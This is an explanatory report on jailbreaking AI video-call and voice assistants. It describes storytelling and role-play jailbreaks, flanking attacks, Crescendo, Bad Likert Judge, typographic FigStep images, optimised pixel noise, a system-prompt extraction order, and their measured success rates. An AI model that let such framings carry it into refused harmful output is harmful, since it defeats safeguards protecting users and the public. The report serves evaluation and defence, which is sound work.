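# Jailbreaks of AI video-call assistants and the design weaknesses behind them

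## What a video-call assistant is and what counts as a jailbreak

A video-call assistant is an AI assistant that takes live camera images and speech from a phone and answers aloud. Someone might use it to identify a plant, or to get through a repair with both hands busy. It runs on a large language model, a program that continues a sequence of text one piece at a time. Its makers have extended the model to accept pictures and sound, and trained it to refuse certain requests, such as those for instructions for making weapons. A jailbreak is an input with which a user gets the model to fulfill a request it was trained to refuse.

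Researchers have published a great deal on jailbreaks of text chatbots and a fair amount on jailbreaks of models that see or hear, but nobody appears to have published a test of jailbreaks through a live video call. The available evidence comes from spoken chats, recorded clips, printed text, and requests that testers send directly to a model through its API, the programming interface that app developers use. How far this evidence applies to a video call depends on how the assistant turns what the camera captures into an answer.

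Among the companies that offer such calls, Google has the fullest public documentation. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* announced that people in more than 200 countries and territories could hold real-time, multimodal conversations (ones that mix speech with other input, such as pictures) with Search Live, the spoken mode of its search engine. In September 2026, Google released Gemini 3.8 Live and a variant that reasons for longer. *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.8 Live Extended Thinking* (Ouyang and Jaganathan, 2026) describes them as Google's most advanced live dialogue models so far. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Launches Gemini 3.8 Live And Extended Thinking* (2026), the standard model is open to everyone in Search Live and the longer-reasoning one to everyone in Gemini Live, the spoken mode of the Gemini app. The same article says the standard model handles visual input in near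 real time.

Less is publicly documented about other companies' assistants. *PhoStream* (Lu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes ByteDance's Doubao, like Gemini, as a phone assistant for real-time multimodal interaction, but this description comes from outside researchers, not ByteDance. OpenAI added a camera to ChatGPT's voice mode in December 2024, but a launch that old is weak evidence of what the app does in late 2026. Outsiders therefore know the most about Google's design, and other vendors' designs may well differ.

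### Inside one second of a call

When someone points a phone at a houseplant and asks whether the cat can safely chew it, the app takes a still picture from the camera, compresses it and sends it to the model. Google's *Live API capabilities guide* tells developers who build on the Live models to send video as individual images, at most one per second. Google's own apps may use a different rate. A model that receives video this way gets a series of still images, so it misses any object that enters and leaves the view between two frames. Experiments that show a model still pictures are therefore more like a live call than they seem.

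The sound travels separately, as a stream of small chunks of raw audio. A voice-activity detector, which tells speech from silence, marks where the user starts and stops speaking. By default, Google's server treats the user's turn as finished after roughly 800 milliseconds of silence. With a much shorter wait, a pause for breath splits one sentence into fragments, and the model loses the connection between them.

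Google keeps most of what happens next private, but academic systems show how such a design can work. *ROMA* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a real-time assistant that follows the input format of Qwen2.5-Omni, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The system cuts the call into one-second units and samples two frames from each. It shrinks each frame to at most 65,536 pixels (a square of 256 by 256) and passes it to a vision encoder, which turns the picture into vectors (lists of numbers that the language model can process alongside words). An audio encoder does the same for the sound, at a resolution of 40 milliseconds. The system then places the picture and sound vectors together between marker tokens and appends the unit to everything that came before. Encoding one unit took 0.37 seconds on average, fast enough to keep pace with the call.

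By the time the model answers the question about the cat, its input is one long sequence. A typical one begins with the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, which might give the assistant a name and a list of subjects to avoid. The earlier questions and answers follow, along with the units of picture and sound, in order of arrival. The model then writes its answer one token at a time. (A token is the unit in which a model reads and writes, often a word or part of one; images and sound also become tokens or token-like vectors.) Each token comes from a probability distribution

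$$P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, X)$$

where $X$ is the whole input sequence and $y_{<i}$ is the part of the answer already written.

When the model itself refuses a request, it generates the refusal with this same formula. Safety fine-tuning, the later training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, shifts the probabilities so that the answer to such a request is likely to begin with a refusal. A jailbreak changes $X$ so that a refusal is no longer the likely beginning. Because the formula applies again at every token, a model that starts to refuse can also begin to comply partway through its answer.

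Finally, the assistant turns its answer into sound. *From Text to Voice* (Laskar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Qwen3-Omni, a later open model in the same family, uses one module to reason and generate text and another to stream speech. So even a model that takes in audio directly may produce a written answer as a step toward a spoken one.

### Transcripts, turns and guardrails

In an older design for voice assistants, a speech recogniser transcribes what the user says, an ordinary text model reads the transcript and writes a reply, and a synthesiser speaks it. Laskar and colleagues at the business-telephone company Dialpad compare this design with models that process sound directly. The older design can use a strong text model, and engineers can trace faults in the transcript, but it passes recognition errors on to the text model, loses tone of voice and adds delay. The direct models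 avoid transcription, but their behaviour is less certain.

One study gave models the same tasks as text and as synthetic speech. The tasks were tool calls, in which the model has to pick a software function and fill in its details. On 313 conversations from the Confetti benchmark, scores fell with speech by 1.8 points for Qwen3-Omni and 4.8 points for OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5. Mostly the models misheard a particular value, often while getting the rest of the tool call broadly right. The tasks were customer-service errands, not forbidden requests, so the drop doesn't measure safety, but it does mean that the same words can produce different behaviour when spoken than when typed.

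Systems also differ in how they handle turns. A turn-taking system waits for the user to finish before it answers, whereas a full-duplex system keeps processing pictures and sound as it speaks. Google's Live API is closer to turn-taking but allows interruptions. When the server detects that the user has started talking over the model, it cancels the answer and the conversation history keeps only the part already sent to the app. ROMA operates more continuously. After every one-second unit, a small extra component estimates the probability that a response is due, and the system speaks only if that estimate passes a threshold. It writes at most 25 tokens per unit, about a second of speech, and continues longer answers in the next unit.

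Current models are not good at any of this. In *OmniInteract*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) played assistants 250 recorded audio-visual streams as if they were live, with the questions spoken on the soundtrack, and graded the content and timing of the answers together. The best overall score was 0.368 out of 1. The best score was only 0.052 where one instruction called for several answers as a task went on. One open model, MiniCPM-o 4.5, was substantially worse at mathematical reasoning when it had to listen and speak at once than when it worked offline. Lu and colleagues used a different set-up in *PhoStream*, updating the video every second and asking each question once. Gemini 3 Pro answered too early in 79% of the cases where the evidence had yet to appear.

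Neither experiment measured refusals. But if competence on recorded material does not reliably carry over to a live stream, there is little reason to assume that safety behaviour does. A model that refuses a request when tested on clips might comply in a call. It is also possible that an attack that depends on the model reading a picture carefully would work on clips but fail in a call, where the model must process audio at the same time.

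Developers can supplement the model's own refusals with a guardrail, a separate classifier that checks inputs or outputs and can block them. In a transcribe-first system, the natural place for one is just after the recogniser, where every spoken request exists as text. Another can check the written answer before the synthesiser voices it. Neither covers the camera feed, which needs its own image classifier. If the assistant can also take actions, such as placing an order, developers can add a further check on the tool call.

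Text checks are harder to place when the model processes sound directly. The native-audio models in Google's Live API return only audio, and developers have to switch on transcripts of the user and the model. A text guardrail would then be checking a transcript, which may not match what the model took from the sound. The answer also reaches the phone in chunks, so a guardrail that waits for the complete answer delays the conversation, while one that checks the chunks as they arrive may intervene after the user has heard the harmful sentence.

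### A five-minute call in tokens

Google's published rates allow a rough estimate of how much a model reads in a call. The safest starting point is Google Cloud's *Provisioned Throughput for Gemini Live API*, because its figures apply to live sessions, though to an older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Live. Each frame counts as 258 tokens and each second of audio as 25. Five minutes at one frame per second therefore come to

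$$300 \times 258 + 300 \times 25 = 77{,}400 + 7{,}500 = 84{,}900$$

input tokens, before the model has said anything. The camera accounts for 91% of them. A system prompt of 1,000 tokens would make up little more than 1% of the sequence. That is not a measure of influence, since training can teach a model to give the system prompt extra weight, but it does show how much of the input comes from a source that the developer has never seen.

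For the newer Gemini 3 and 4 families, Google's *Media resolution* lists one set of token rates for video and another for single images. It is unclear which set applies to live frames, which are video that arrives as single images. The audio rate is still 25 tokens per second.

| Rate applied | Tokens per frame | Five-minute total, with audio |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Live, live sessions | 258 | 84,900 |
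| Gemini 3 and 4, video, default | 70 | 28,500 |
| Gemini 3 and 4, video, high | 280 | 91,500 |
| Gemini 3 and 4, single image, default | 1,120 | 343,500 |

Other evidence does not settle the question. Google charges $1.00 per million tokens or $0.002 per minute for image and video input to Gemini 3.1 Flash Live. Those prices imply about 2,000 tokens a minute, roughly half of what the lowest rate in the table would give. The session limits suggest a higher rate. *Limits and specs*, from Google's app-development platform Firebase, gives the context window, the most that the model can hold at once, as 128,000 tokens and derives from it a limit of about two minutes for video with audio. At 1,120 tokens per frame, the window would fill in just under two minutes. But the limit for audio alone is 15 minutes, and at 25 tokens per second audio would take well over an hour to fill the same window,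 so the session limits are poor evidence about the rates.

The rate matters for jailbreaks because it determines how much the model can read. Google recommends the higher video setting for dense text and small details, and considers the default sufficient for recognising most actions. A typographic prompt, which is a request written as text inside a picture or video, may therefore work at one setting and be illegible at another. Experiments that use sharp, full-size images give these prompts a better chance of working than many calls would.

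A five-minute call also exceeds the two-minute default, so the developer must turn on session management, such as compressing the older part of the conversation. Until that happens, the model processes the earlier material again with each new request. In Google Cloud's example, a user sends ten seconds of video and sound (2,830 tokens), then forty seconds of speech alone (another 1,000). To answer the second request, the model processes all 3,830 tokens because the first batch is still in session memory. Similarly, a sheet of paper shown at the start of a call remains part of the input after the user points the phone at something else. Multi-turn attacks, which spread a jailbreak over several exchanges, depend on this kind of memory.

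### The user as attacker, and the stranger's sign

In a jailbreak, the person on the call tries to break the rules, for example by writing a forbidden request on a card and holding it up to the camera. Prompt injection instead relies on instructions hidden in material that the model reads, often planted by someone other than the user. For example, a shopkeeper might print instructions on a poster so that passing customers' assistants will recommend the shop, in which case the customers are the victims.

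The card and the poster can look much the same to the model. Both reach it as vectors from the vision encoder, and nothing in those vectors records who wrote the words or why. Sound has the same problem, because a voice from a television arrives on the same audio track as the user's. The two attacks therefore share a technical weakness, and an experiment on one can help explain the other. They differ in who gets hurt and in what would count as a fix. An assistant that ignored all instructions in pictures would be well protected against posters, but it would still be exposed to a user who asks aloud. It would also be less useful to someone who wants help following a printed recipe.

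Attackers also differ in how much access they have to the model. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's answers. In a white-box attack, the attacker also uses the model's internal values to calculate how each small change to an image or a sound shifts the probability of a wanted answer, and adjusts the input step by step. This is possible with open models such as Qwen3-Omni and Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal, which attackers can run on their own computers. Gemini's internal values aren't available, so an attacker would have to develop a white-box attack on another model and hope it also worked on Gemini. In a real call, the lens, lighting and compression would also alter the input before it reached the encoder, and the attack would have to work despite those changes.

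A caller on a consumer app has narrow black-box access, limited more or less to talking and pointing the phone. Testers who use an API can do more. Google's Live API, for instance, lets a developer load earlier turns into a conversation and label them as the user's or the model's. API testers can also send a clean image file instead of relying on a hand-held camera. A jailbreak that works through an API may depend on one of these advantages, so it needs a second test in the app to show whether ordinary users could repeat it.

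### Attack success rate

Researchers usually report the strength of an attack as its attack success rate, the share of forbidden requests for which the attack obtains a harmful answer, as scored by a stated judge. For $N$ requests,

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J(r_i, a_i)$$

where $a_i$ is the answer to request $r_i$, and $J$ is 1 if the judge considers the answer harmful and 0 if not. The formula is simple, but $J$ hides a good deal. The judge may be a word search for stock refusals, a second language model that reads the answer, or a person. A word search will count any answer that lacks an apology as a success, however useless the answer is.

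Suppose an attack works on 10% of requests and a judge catches 90% of harmful answers. If the judge also flags 2% of harmless answers by mistake, the reported success rate is $0.9 \times 10\% + 0.02 \times 90\% = 10.8\%$, which is close to the true rate. If it flags 20% of them, the reported rate for the same attack is 27%. Automated judges also sometimes disagree with each other, even on fairly concrete questions. When Laskar and colleagues used language models to grade tool calls, open judges with at least 8 billion parameters agreed with commercial ones a little over 80% of the time. Whether an answer is harmful is a vaguer question than whether a tool call is correct. With a voice assistant, a judge that reads text also needs a transcript of the spoken answer, and transcription adds its own errors.

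The number of attempts can matter even more. Models choose their tokens partly at random, so the same request may fail once and succeed the next time. If each attempt on request $i$ succeeds independently with probability $p_i$, and the researchers count the request as broken when any of $k$ attempts works, the rate becomes

$$\text{ASR}_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

With $p_i = 0.05$ for every request, the rate is 5% for one attempt, 40% for ten and over 99% for a hundred. If instead 5% of the requests always succeed and the others never do, the rate is 5% for any number of attempts. Both models have the same single-attempt rate, but the first is far less safe against someone who keeps trying.

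Repeated attempts also magnify the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers, an attack that never works will appear to succeed at least once in ten tries about 18% of the time. Success rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the judge and the number of attempts are the same. For video-call assistants, the success rate over many attempts is probably more relevant, because a caller can repeat or rephrase a question in a few seconds, as long as the judge rarely flags harmless answers.

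## Tests carried out on consumer apps

A forbidden request to a finished app has to get past all the company's safeguards, including the model's safety fine-tuning, the system prompt and any guardrails. An API test may skip some of these layers, so app tests are the closest to what a caller would experience. However, testers usually have to run them by hand, so the tests tend to be small and soon go out of date. A detailed test of a voice assistant dates from May 2024 and covers only speech, with no camera input.

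### ChatGPT's voice mode in 2024

In *Voice Jailbreak Attacks Against GPT-4o*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested the voice mode of the ChatGPT phone app. They chose 30 questions, five from each of six categories that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited. A speech synthesiser read the questions, and the researchers played the recordings by hand from a laptop about 10 centimetres from the phone, with no background noise. Two researchers then judged whether each response answered the question. The study took about 1,000 conversations.

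The researchers first asked the questions plainly. They then put each question inside five well-known jailbreak texts that had worked on the typed versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Finally, they put each question inside three short stories they had written themselves. The table gives the share of attempts in which the app answered.

| Category | Plain question | Old text jailbreak, read aloud | Question inside a story |
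|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 0% | 4% | 80% |
| Privacy violations | 0% | 0% | 87% |
| Fraud | 20% | 4% | 93% |
| Hate speech | 40% | 4% | 80% |
| Physical harm | 40% | 8% | 80% |
| Pornography | 40% | 0% | 47% |
| All six | 23% | 3% | 78% |

The rise from 23% with plain asking to 78% with the story jailbreaks is a fairer comparison than the paper's headline rise from 3% to 78%, because the 3% comes from old jailbreaks, which did worse than no jailbreak at all. Even the weakest of the three stories worked on 22 of the 30 questions, against 7 for plain asking. If the 30 questions were a random sample, the 95% intervals would be roughly 56–86% and 12–41%, which do not overlap. The results for individual categories are much less certain, because with five questions in each, a single answer moves the plain rate by 20 points.

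The old jailbreaks failed partly because they were long. They averaged 422 words and took 171 seconds to read out, and the app sometimes mistook a pause between sentences for the end of the turn and replied before the question was read out. It also refused most of them with the same short sentence, even when Shen and colleagues replaced the forbidden question with a harmless one, such as a simple sum. The refusals therefore depended on the text around the question, and the researchers suspected an undisclosed safeguard that recognises known jailbreaks.

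The stories averaged 25 words and took eight seconds. Each had an invented setting, a role for the assistant and a request, which the researchers rewrote as part of the plot. The setting included an assurance that nothing bad was happening. The researchers gave the setting and role first, let the assistant respond, and then made the request. They tested variations of one story to see which parts mattered. The full version worked 73% of the time. The success rate fell to 60% when everything was in a single turn, 53% without the assurance and 47% without the role. The rewritten request alone worked 30% of the time.

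With two turns, the input already contains the assistant's agreement to play along when the request arrives, which may make a refusal less likely. But the difference is only four questions out of 30, and the experiment did not examine the model's internal workings.

Some of the rewritten requests were milder than the originals, which complicates the comparison. For instance, a question about how to evade tax became one about evasion methods for the purpose of recognising evaders. Across all six categories, rewriting alone raised the rate only from 23% to 30%. For hate speech, however, it raised the rate from 40% to 80%, and adding stories did not increase it further. The evidence for storytelling is much stronger for illegal activity and privacy, where the app answered neither the original nor the rewritten questions when they were asked without a story.

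The researchers also tried refinements borrowed from fiction, such as telling the story in the third person or leading up to the request with an easier question on the same subject. The easier question raised the success rate on pornography questions from 40% to 60%, which is only one more answer out of five. In Chinese, plain asking worked on 30% of the questions and a story worked on 73%. The same story had also worked on 73% in English, so the weakness was not peculiar to English. However, Chinese has plentiful training data, and the result may not carry over to smaller languages.

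The content of the app's answers also matters. The 30 questions ranged from making a chemical weapon to removing watermarks from pictures. In one success that the researchers reproduced, the assistant planned a bank robbery, but the plan listed common knowledge such as the need for reconnaissance and a getaway driver. When they used the same story to ask about the chemical weapon, the assistant refused.

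### The product since then

It isn't certain which system Shen and colleagues tested. OpenAI had announced GPT-4o, a model that processes sound directly, in May 2024, but had not yet released its new audio features. The Decoder's *Creative stories can jailbreak ChatGPT voice, study finds* pointed out that the app was probably still using the voice feature from September 2023, perhaps with GPT-4o as the underlying model. That feature transcribed speech and passed the text to the model. The researchers asked the plain questions in three synthetic voices and got identical success rates in every category, as one would expect if the model received only a transcript. However, a model that processed the audio directly would have produced the same pattern if the differences between the voices didn't affect its answers. If The Decoder was right, the experiment mostly tested a text model on transcribed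 speech, and it is weak evidence about assistants that process sound directly.

OpenAI has replaced the voice mode twice since. Advanced Voice Mode reached subscribers in July 2024 and free users in August 2025, according to *ChatGPT Gets seamless voice mode* (2025). In July 2026, OpenAI made GPT-Live-1 the default for paying users and a smaller version the default for everyone else. Both models are full-duplex. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the system checks both the user's speech and the model's output during the conversation. It can interrupt an answer, play a spoken safety message or, in higher-risk cases, end the call. According to Willison's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), the model also hands harder questions to GPT-5.5 in the background, so a forbidden answer may come from either model.

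The change to full-duplex conversation could help an attacker. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* says that the turn-based models could mistake a brief pause for the end of a turn, and presents full-duplex conversation as the remedy. In 2024 this fault accidentally protected the app by cutting off long jailbreak texts before the question. A full-duplex assistant might take in the whole text, though its new checks might then block the jailbreak. This would be easy to test.

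IT Brief UK reported that GPT-Live did not support video or screen sharing in ChatGPT when it launched in July 2026. The earlier turn-based models remained available for mobile conversations that needed those features, according to Thurrott (2026), and Willison describes the model behind the previous voice mode as dating from the GPT-4o era. At launch, therefore, someone who turned on the camera was using an older model than someone who only talked. OpenAI's account of the new safeguards covers GPT-Live, so the camera mode may not have had all of them.

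### Seventeen web products

Storytelling was also an effective jailbreak technique in a broader test of typed chat. *Investigating LLM Jailbreaking of Popular Generative AI Web Products*, by the security company Palo Alto Networks' threat-research team, Unit 42, covers 17 products from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz's list of the 50 most popular. The team tested each product's default model through its ordinary web page, and had expected the companies' added protections to make the products robust. The findings were current as of November 10, 2024. Palo Alto Networks sells protection for AI applications, so it has an interest in finding weaknesses.

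The testers had eight goals. Five were to elicit content that violated safety rules, on self-harm, malware, hate, weapons and crime. The other three were to make the apps leak their system prompt, training data or personal information. For each goal, the testers used six single-turn strategies, which need only one message, and two multi-turn ones. Each strategy had five prompts, and the testers replayed each prompt five times and checked the responses by hand. Across all the apps, they made 2,550 single-turn and 850 multi-turn attempts per goal.

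All 17 products failed in some way. Storytelling was the most effective strategy, with success rates of 52% to 74% depending on the goal, followed closely by role play at 49% to 70%. "Do anything now", an old jailbreak that tells the model to adopt a persona without rules, worked only 7.5% to 9.2% of the time. Unit 42 attributed its decline to better safety training against known attacks. These per-attempt rates probably understate what a persistent user could achieve.

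Unit 42's conclusion that multi-turn strategies generally beat single-turn ones on the safety goals, with success rates of 40–55% against 21–28%, rests on a misleading comparison. The team had picked the two multi-turn strategies it had seen work best, which it acknowledged could bias the result. The single-turn average also includes a trick of making the model repeat a word or character, which never worked on a safety goal. A story in a single message did better than either multi-turn strategy. Crescendo, which starts with innocent questions and gradually escalates, succeeded 43% of the time, and Bad Likert Judge, which asks the model to rate harmful answers on a scale and then write examples for each rating, succeeded 46% of the time.

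The products were much better at protecting confidential information than at following their safety rules. Ordering a product to ignore its instructions and reveal its system prompt worked in 9.9% of attempts, far more often than any other strategy. One product reproduced material from a web page in its training data after a tester asked it to repeat a letter thousands of times. The testers did not get personal information from any product.

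The test does not show how much the companies' added protections helped, because Unit 42 did not run the same prompts on the models without those protections. A product could block half of the attacks its model would have let through and still count as vulnerable. The team also kept the products anonymous, so outsiders can't find out which ones have improved.

In 2024, one team speaking to ChatGPT and another typing to 17 products both found that short stories worked well and famous jailbreak texts worked badly. This agreement is more persuasive than either study's success rate. A story needs no special file or software, and a caller can tell one aloud. Of the attacks tested that year, storytelling is the most likely to work on a video call, unless later safety training has made assistants resist it.

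### Newer tests and the camera modes

A 2026 comparison suggests that developers have made very uneven progress against jailbreaks. The research nonprofit FAR.AI combined more than 60 published jailbreak techniques and ran 1,500 attacks on each of four leading models, using requests about weapons and cyberattacks. It counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports 448 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5, 249 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding one cost about $58 on Grok and $278 on Gemini, while FAR.AI spent the equivalent of more than $14,200 on the other two models without finding any.

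Unit 42's success against every app it tested in 2024 therefore doesn't mean that every current product is equally easy to break. FAR.AI's ranking also doesn't transfer directly to video calls, because the announcement mentions neither speech nor cameras, and Google's live conversations run on separate Live models. Some of the attacks may also be as awkward to say aloud as the long texts were in 2024.

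None of these tests used a live camera, so none is direct evidence about the camera modes of ChatGPT, Gemini Live, Grok, Meta AI or Doubao. Public incident reports would also be an incomplete guide. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell companies about jailbreaks they find. Gleave runs FAR.AI and so has a stake in how companies treat outside testers, but if the complaint is even partly right, some discoveries will never become public. A shortage of published camera incidents would then be weak evidence that the attacks rarely work.

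### How serious a jailbreak is

A success rate counts every harmful answer equally, whether it concerns watermarks or chemical weapons. It also doesn't show whether an attack can be reused. Suppose testers try ten attack texts on ten forbidden requests, and 10 of the 100 combinations succeed. One text might have worked on all ten requests, or all ten texts might have worked only on the same fairly harmless request. The rate is 10% in both cases, but only the first gives an attacker a text that works on every request tested. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, makes the same distinction by calling a jailbreak universal if the same added text works across many different requests.

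In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, had a draft method for rating severity out for comment. It applies only to jailbreaks of cybersecurity safeguards, as Kumari, in *Explained*, reports. Under the framework, assessors score a jailbreak from zero to three on each of four factors:

- **Capability gain:** how much the jailbreak lets an attacker do that existing models and tools do not. A three means that the model performs cyberattacks about as well as it would without safeguards.
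- **Capability scope:** how widely it applies. A zero means one specific action or target, and a three means at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without a redesign.
- **Ease of deployment:** how little skill and effort it takes. A three means that a novice can use it to automate an attack.
- **Ease of discovery:** how easily others can find it. A three means that anyone can look it up.

Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes a system that rates jailbreaks from low to critical, using two factors for severity and two for likelihood. Capability gain matters most because it limits how far the other scores can move the result. If a jailbroken model helps someone flood a website with traffic, for example, the gain may be zero because black-market services already sell such attacks. The baseline rises as other tools improve, so the same jailbreak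 could score lower in 2028 than in 2026. The Forum is taking comments until December 21, 2026, and advises against relying on the system before then.

Most of the questions in the 2024 ChatGPT study have nothing to do with cybersecurity, so the framework would not cover them. If its logic were applied anyway, the stories would score high on ease of deployment, since they took eight seconds to say, and on ease of discovery, since the paper printed them. But a robbery plan at the level of a heist film gives nobody a new capability, so the attack could easily get a low rating despite working 78% of the time. An attack that worked 2% of the time but produced a usable cyberweapon would be far more serious.

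The emphasis on capability gain makes sense for hacking, where the danger is that the attacker learns to do something new, but it fits other harms on a consumer app less well. Material that encourages self-harm is available elsewhere, so an assistant that produced it would score close to zero on this measure. Yet hearing it from a friendly voice during a bad night could seriously harm a vulnerable person. The Forum stresses that a score of zero doesn't mean harmless, and it leaves such cases to a platform's ordinary policies. On video-call assistants, these cases may be more common than those involving capability gain.

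The severity of a jailbreak also depends on what the assistant is connected to. Kumari reports that Microsoft recommends judging an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access or automated actions, and not by the jailbreak technique alone. OpenAI states that the GPT-Live models could not run code at launch and had little access to tools except through the models they delegate to. Jailbreaking such an assistant mostly affects what it says, but would matter more if the assistant could also send messages or place orders.

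### Finding the fault

When an app gives a harmful answer, every layer of protection between the user and the answer has failed. An outsider usually can't tell why, because different faults look the same on the phone. In the 2024 test, the model may have detected the request inside the story and answered anyway, or safety fine-tuning may never have trained it to detect requests placed there. If OpenAI was running a separate classifier, it may have checked only for the wording of known jailbreaks. Each of these faults would need a different repair.

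Testers can narrow down why a request was refused by changing one thing at a time. Shen and colleagues kept a famous jailbreak text but replaced the forbidden question with a harmless one. The refusals continued, which showed that the jailbreak text was enough to trigger them. Shen and colleagues still couldn't tell whether a classifier or the model itself was refusing. To find out, testers have to switch off the safety layers one by one, which usually requires the developer's cooperation. OpenAI's own testers, for example, tested GPT-Live's safety training without the system-level checks.

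Results from tests on apps can also go out of date quickly. Shen and colleagues saw no update to the model during their ten days of testing, but they reported their findings to OpenAI before publication. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. A company can also change the model, the system prompt or a guardrail without telling anyone. The only way to know whether an old attack still works is to run it again and record the date and the app version.

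In 2024, the researchers had to play every recording by hand because OpenAI offered the voice mode only in its app. Testers can now automate spoken attacks on the newer model, GPT‑Live‑1, which OpenAI opened to developers in September 2026 (*Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*). Tests through the API would miss any safeguard that exists only in the ChatGPT app, and they would not cover the older models that handled the app's video calls when GPT-Live launched.

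## Laboratory experiments with recorded speech and video

Laboratory tests cover the pictures and video that the tests on consumer apps left out. Researchers send prepared files to a model, through an API or on their own computers, and a program scores the answers. This lets them run far more trials than they could by talking to a phone. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) sent 88,480 queries for *Breaking Multimodal LLM Safety via Video-Driven Prompting*. Unlike a live camera feed, though, the file reaches the model exactly as the researchers made it.

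Most of the attacks work in one of two ways. Some use optimisation to find changes to a picture's pixels or a recording's samples that a person would hardly notice. Others convey the request through the meaning or layout of content that looks or sounds ordinary, such as a page of writing or a story.

### Changes found by optimisation

An attacker with white-box access starts from a harmless picture or recording $x$ and looks for a small change $\delta$ that makes a wanted answer more likely:

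$$\max_{\delta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(y^*_i \mid y^*_{<i},\ x+\delta,\ c)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |\delta_j|\le\epsilon\ \text{for every}\ j$$

Here $y^*$ is the text the attacker wants the model to produce, $c$ is the rest of the input, and $\epsilon$ limits how much any pixel or sound sample may change.

Wang, He and colleagues tested how well such changes carry over to other models. They used VisualADV, a published picture optimised on an older open model, MiniGPT-4. The table gives the share of requests that produced a harmful answer when sent with an ordinary picture, with the optimised picture, and in the form of FigStep, an attack that uses plain writing in a picture.

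| Target model | Ordinary picture | Optimised picture | FigStep |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA2-7B | 16.2% | 25.4% | 35.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 1.2% | 1.8% | 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.0% | 4.2% | 25.7% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1.3% | 1.3% | 22.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0% | 0.6% | 14.4% |

On four of the five models, the optimised picture added at most 0.6 percentage points, which for Gemini was one request out of 160. Optimised video seems to have similar limits. *Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Video-based MLLMs* reports that existing methods have significant limitations against video models whose internals the attacker can't see, partly because they alter only a few key frames. The paper proposes a method meant to transfer better, but it deals with errors in ordinary video tasks, not with jailbreaks.

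Of the attacks that laboratories have tried, optimised noise is therefore probably the least threatening to a video-call assistant whose internals stay private.

### Requests written in a picture

Most later work on typographic jailbreaks builds on FigStep, by Yichen Gong and colleagues. FigStep turns a forbidden question into the heading of an unfinished list, makes a picture of the list, and adds a harmless typed request to complete it. A safeguard that checks only the typed text therefore finds nothing harmful. Anyone with a word processor could make such a picture, and the attack worked on 14% to 35% of requests in the tests above.

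However, FigStep differs from a plainly typed request in two ways. It moves the request into a picture and also recasts it as a list to fill in, which might help even in typed form. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a closer comparison in *Jailbreaking Multimodal Large Language Models using Multi-Clip Video*. They gave eight open models short generated videos on the subject of each request and either typed the request or wrote it into the video, with nearly the same fictional story around it. With four clips per video, the written version worked more often on seven of the eight models, by between 1 and 18.5 points. On LLaVA-Video-7B, it worked 16 points less often. Kang and colleagues suspect that this model reads text in pictures poorly, which would make it less likely to follow a request written there.

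Attack images that contain written words work better when they also illustrate the forbidden subject. Wang, He and colleagues tested an earlier set of attack images that contained an illustration, words or both. Averaged over the five models, the illustration alone worked on 7.7% of requests, the words alone on 12.5% and the combination on 24%.

The subject of the request also matters. On Qwen2-VL-7B, FigStep obtained harmful answers to 63% of requests about malware but only 10% of those for hate speech. This is roughly what one would expect, because FigStep is built around lists of steps, which usually suit writing malware better than writing hate speech.

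### Forbidden questions between harmless ones

Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *'Do as I say not as I do'*, tried storytelling on Google's Gemini by sending MP3 recordings of English speech through the API. In their Flanking Attack, the forbidden question sits between harmless ones, and a fictional setting links them. They tested 2,100 prompts in seven categories that Google's usage policy forbids, including privacy violations and misinformation. The attack succeeded 81% of the time overall, and between 67% and 93% depending on the category. Gemini's defences were generally effective when the recording contained only the forbidden question.

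The 81% result is close to the 78% that researchers got in 2024 by playing short stories to ChatGPT's voice mode. Typed stories also did well in Unit 42's test of web products, which suggests that the story matters more than whether it is spoken. Confirming this would require comparing typed and spoken versions of the same prompts on one model with one judge. The 81% also depends on the judging, because Chiu and colleagues used a language model in a partly automated process to decide whether an answer broke the policy.

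This is the easiest of the laboratory attacks to imagine in a call, because it needs only a voice. An uploaded recording reaches the model whole, but a live assistant that takes turns may answer the first harmless question as soon as the caller pauses. The forbidden question would then arrive in a later turn, after the assistant had already joined in the story. This interruption wouldn't necessarily protect the assistant, because spreading a story over two turns slightly helped the attack in the ChatGPT test.

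### Video against still images

Video might itself weaken a model's refusals, or it might only have the weaknesses that still pictures already have. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2025) argued early on, in *VideoJail*, that video adds a weakness. They used a video generator to amplify the harmful content of a picture, and a text prompt to direct the model's attention to a request embedded in the video. They report average success rates of 96.5% on LLaVA-Video and 96.0% on Qwen2-VL. Because Gemini 1.5 Flash could detect harmful pictures, they used a jigsaw-like arrangement for that model and reached 92.1%.

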